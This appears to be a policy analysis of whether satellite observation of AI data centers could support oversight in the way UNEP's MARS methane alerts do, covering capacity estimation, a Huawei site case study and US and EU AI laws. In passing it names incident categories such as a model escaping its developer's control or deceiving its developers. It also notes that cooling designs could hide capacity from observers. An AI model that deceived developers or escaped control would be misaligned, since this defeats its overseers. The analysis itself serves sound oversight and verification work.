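Researchers now also use satellites to watch AI data centers, the large buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that such images could help verify future international agreements on AI. MARS offers a rough test of this idea, because IMEO has spent almost four years telling governments and companies what satellites found at their facilities. Turkmenistan's companies repaired eight leaks, although no known law required them to answer an alert.

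### The argument in four premises

By analogy with methane, watching data centers from outside would change how companies behave if four things were true:

1. Outsiders can see something that matters.
2. What they see reaches a body with power over the people responsible.
3. That body must act on it.
4. Its action changes what those people do.

The methane record most strongly supports the premise that outsiders can see something that matters. Governments and operators have explained the emissions at more than 170 sources. The record gives mixed support to the premise that the news reaches a body with power. Having a focal point seems to help, but many focal points have no authority over operators.

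Nobody is required to act on a MARS alert. Operators may still respond without a legal duty, as they did in California, where they answered 94% of CARB's notices before the law required them to. There is little evidence in the methane record about what happens when the duty falls on the authority that receives the alert rather than on the operator. California's and the EU's methane rules both impose such a duty, but neither has a published response rate.

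The evidence on whether action changes conduct is also mixed. IMEO has confirmed reductions at only about 3% of the sources in its alerts, whereas operators in California stopped every leak they learned about from CARB. An alert seems to work best when the operator did not know about the problem, wants to fix it, and already answers to whoever sends the alert. Data center operators meet the last condition in some countries, but they rarely meet the first two.

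### What observers can see

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates for AI data centers. According to its *AI data centers*, these covered 86 sites in September 2026, with about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Its *Methodology* put the estimated share at 46% by 3 December, although the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

The group finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Cooling is the most useful, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts count the cooling units and estimate each one's capacity from its type and size. They then calculate how much power the computers can draw:

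IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, compared with about 212 megawatts calculated from a permit document.

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. It tuned its model with some of the same figures it used to check it, so the check is weaker evidence than the blind tests that Sherwin and colleagues ran on methane satellites. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

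To estimate a data center's computing capacity from its power, Epoch AI has to work out which chips it contains. If the owner has not said, Epoch AI infers them from the chips the company was buying at the time. It expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

An outsider can learn a lot about a data center without the owner's help. Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examined three groups of nearly identical buildings on a Huawei campus. One group had so few cooling towers that it was unlikely to house powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two groups had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

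Images also suggested which of the four buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves while the satellite records the image. Cottier and Bye concluded that three buildings were in use and the fourth would open by December.

They estimated that the working buildings had 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Some of the evidence did not come from images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in the database, gives only 170 megawatts for the three working buildings because the analysts assumed that about 76% of the racks were occupied, a reported figure for the whole district.

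### What an alert would have to allege

A methane alert doesn't need to include an explanation of why the plume matters. But a large data center is usually legal, so an alert that one exists or is running gives an authority no grounds to act. The alert would also need to include which rule the owner or user had broken, and how.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Horinger's chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ calculations a second at full speed. If all of them worked on one model at 40% of that speed, the training would pass the threshold after:

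10²⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10²⁰ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

The answer would be 41 days at the lowest estimate of the site's capacity and 10 days at the highest. This uncertainty makes little difference to whether the site deserves attention. But the calculation shows only what the chips could do. If Huawei had used them for a month to answer customers' questions, the fans would have turned and the towers steamed in much the same way.

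| Allegation | What images can show | What else the observer would need |
|---|---|---|
| The site has more gas turbines than its permit allows | The number of turbines | The permit |
| The site has more capacity than its owner declared | Cooling equipment, and so approximate power | The declaration |
| The owner obtained chips in breach of export controls | A building suited to such chips | The type of chip and how the owner got it |
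| A developer trained a model above the legal threshold without publishing the required safety framework | Whether the site is large enough and running | Who used the chips, for what and for how long |
| A developer lost control of a model | Nothing | A report from the developer or an insider |

The first allegation has already led to a change at one data center. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image showed 12 by October.

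An alert could be useful here because people could count the turbines, a permit set the limit, and local authorities had power over the site. But the rule concerned air pollution, and the company did not have to change anything about the models it was training. For Colossus 2, the company put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, "possibly to secure faster approval", according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

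### Fewer sites, but hidden users

Some of the obstacles that MARS faces would be smaller for an authority watching AI data centers. IMEO checks more than 3,800 sites each morning and often struggles to identify the operator. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity, and the owners of the largest are well known. The authority could find a contact at each one before it needed to send an alert.

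The count of 86 leaves out more than half of the world's capacity, though. Epoch AI says that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together provide a significant amount of computing. Some large buildings are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can house tens of thousands of Amazon's chips. Nobody designs a methane leak to escape detection, but a company or government could choose a cooling system to help hide a data center's capacity.

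Knowing the owner may not be enough either, because AI laws mostly bind the developer of a model, who may only rent the chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, whose chips belong to SpaceX's AI division, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. No satellite image could have revealed the change. This agreement is public, but Epoch AI says such arrangements are often secret. An alert might therefore have to name a "potential developer", as MARS names a potential operator, but with even less evidence.

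### A training run is not a leak

UNEP could assume that many operators did not know about their leaks and would gain by fixing them. Neither assumption fits a company training a large model, because the company knows about the training and has paid a great deal for it.

Stopping an AI data center is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, the equipment at the 946-megawatt Colossus 2 cost about $25 billion. If it lasts five years, each idle day wastes more than $13 million. By contrast, repairing the compressor station's leak of 3.6 tonnes an hour would save its operator about $4.9 million a year.

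In the methane record, the nearest equivalent to a training run is a release that the operator intended and the rules allowed. Operators usually only had to explain such releases, and a developer could answer an alert with an explanation too.

Some problems at an AI company, such as thieves copying its model or the model escaping its control, resemble methane leaks because the company would not want them and might be grateful for a warning. But a satellite could not detect these events, and most of what outsiders can see is what the company meant to build.

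The two exceptions are companies that rent out chips, which may not know what their customers are training, and chipmakers, which may not know where their products ended up. Either could learn something new from an outside report. An alert is also more likely to succeed if the request is easy to meet. A developer that would refuse to stop a training run might still publish a missing document, because publishing it takes little effort and the omission is embarrassing.

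### Governments and their own companies

A government may also have less reason to act against an AI company than against the operator of a leaking pipeline. The Federation of American Scientists notes that countries have made AI, including its military uses, a national priority. A milder conflict of interest already exists where a government's focal point for methane works for the national oil company.

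An alert about Horinger, for example, might not reach anyone with both the power and a reason to act on it. American officials have good reason to care about Huawei's capacity, but they cannot inspect a building in Inner Mongolia. Chinese officials can, but they have little reason to act on a complaint from an American research group. The same problem would arise in reverse for a site in Tennessee.

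The EU tried to solve the same problem with foreign methane by setting conditions on imported fuel. The closest equivalent for data centers is chip export controls. These give a government some influence over foreign sites but not over its own companies, and they would be weaker at a site like Horinger that uses Huawei's own chips.

### Whether any authority has to act

The AI laws below give authorities powers that officials can choose not to use. None of these laws requires an authority to investigate when an outsider measures a data center's capacity.

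| Law | How outside evidence can arrive | What the authority must do | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | A panel of independent experts votes to send an alert | Tell the member states' AI Board about any measures it takes | Use its powers to assess the matter |
| California, SB 53 | Anyone reports a "critical safety incident" | Nothing specific for reports from the public | Review the report and pass it to other authorities |
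| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Anyone reports a "critical safety incident" | Consider passing incident reports to the attorney general | Review the report and pass it to other authorities |

The EU's procedure looks most like MARS. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, 60 independent experts advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. They can send it a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. At least a simple majority of the panel should agree to an alert, according to a recital to the implementing regulation reproduced by Springlex (2025).

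After an alert, the Commission "may exercise the powers" the Act gives it to assess the matter, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu, but is not required to. The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the company that provides the model. A satellite analyst would therefore have to link a data center to a particular model, then persuade members of the panel to take up the case.

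The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to review incident reports from developers but only permits it to review those from the public. Anyone can submit a report through a portal offered by Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An image of a data center would not qualify by itself, because none of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident concerns computing capacity. They cover deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, other catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways.

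An outsider could instead send California's attorney general evidence that a large developer had failed to publish its safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than the cost of leaving Colossus 2 idle for two hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but the text of the law supports this claim. The lack of systematic checks makes outside evidence more valuable to the state, but officials are still free to ignore it.

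New York's law makes the same distinction. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill as introduced that January, requires a new office in the Department of Financial Services to review developers' reports and allows it to review the public's. The governor signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note on the law firm Wiley's website. IRMI, an insurance publisher, points out that private citizens cannot sue under the act, so they could not go to court if the office ignored their report.

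At the federal level, the main arrangement for testing new models before release is voluntary and covers access to models, not evidence about buildings. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the arrangement. Three major proposals were before Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none was law. Each would give the government the power to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see much of what a satellite cannot.

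Officials have good reason to want discretion over which reports they investigate. If they had to investigate every one, a rival company or a campaign group could fill their time with weak cases. But discretion only helps if officials are willing to act. CARB chose to send its early notices and follow them up, and it got answers, though a less willing agency with the same powers could have achieved nothing.

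### The case for watching without a duty

Outside observation might be worth paying for even if nobody ever had to act on it, because it corrects false impressions. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but an investor who relied on the announcement would have misjudged the schedule.

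The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images pointed to only 350 megawatts of cooling at the site. By August 2026, Epoch AI's estimate had risen to 946 megawatts of IT power. The gigawatt claim seems to have been several months premature, which matters in an industry where the record for the largest site doubles within a year.

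Observation can also inform export controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs estimates of China's compute to enforce its existing policies and see how companies get around them. The Horinger study gives officials a figure for what Huawei has built with its own chips. They can use it to adjust the controls even though Huawei has no duty to respond.

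The same applies to rival states that want to check each other. The United States and the Soviet Union relied partly on their own satellites to verify the arms agreements they signed in 1972. Each could respond to a breach itself, without needing an outside body to take up its complaint. Such rivalry is the best argument for watching data centers without a duty to act, since the observer already has a motive and some power to respond.

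It would still require an agreement about something visible. Suppose two countries agreed to keep each site below 300 megawatts of IT power. Estimates can be off by a factor of up to 1.4, so an estimate of 350 megawatts could easily come from a site within the limit. An accuser would want an estimate above 420 megawatts, or an inspection. A limit on computing capacity would be harder to check, because the highest plausible figure for Horinger is almost four times the lowest. Satellite images could not show whether a site was obeying a limit on what its chips may be used for.

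These benefits mostly help people outside the data center make better decisions, but they give a company little reason to train its models more safely.

### What to copy from MARS and what to correct

An alert service for data centers could copy IMEO's rule that a second analyst must confirm each detection, which might have caught the mistake about the condensers in Wisconsin. It could also delay publication, as IMEO does, to let owners correct errors about their equipment. The delay would matter little because these sites take many months to build.

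IMEO's practice of checking later images would work for anything visible, as the falling number of turbines in Memphis showed. Its practice of treating a site as one case, instead of sending a new alert for every image, would also work.

The way alerts reach their recipients needs more change. Because there are so few large sites, a data center service could write to the owner, the known users and a named regulator on the same day, instead of relying on a government to pass the alert on. Each alert should also state which rule the service believes someone has broken. If the service cannot name one, the site belongs in a public database like Epoch AI's instead of an alert.

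The service should also count unchecked replies separately from those that an authority has confirmed with documents or a visit, and publish both counts. Under IMEO's formula, a developer's reply that its chips were doing routine work for customers would count as a response even if it were false. The service could publish these counts without revealing trade secrets, because it would disclose only the category of each answer.

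The authority's own duty could be limited to acknowledging each alert, comparing it with the permits and company reports it already holds, and publishing within 60 days whether it had found a breach or closed the case. Officials could still choose not to punish anyone, but they could no longer ignore an alert without leaving a record. The workload would be manageable, since two alerts a year for every site in Epoch AI's database would make 172 cases, and CARB sent 128 notices after a single campaign in 2023.

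Such a duty would achieve little unless the law also contained limits or declarations that outsiders could compare with what they see. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that decide which developers and models SB 53 covers, and must consider whether people other than the developer could verify them. It could use this review to recommend that large developers declare which data centers they train in and how much capacity they use there, which would give satellite analysts specific claims to check.
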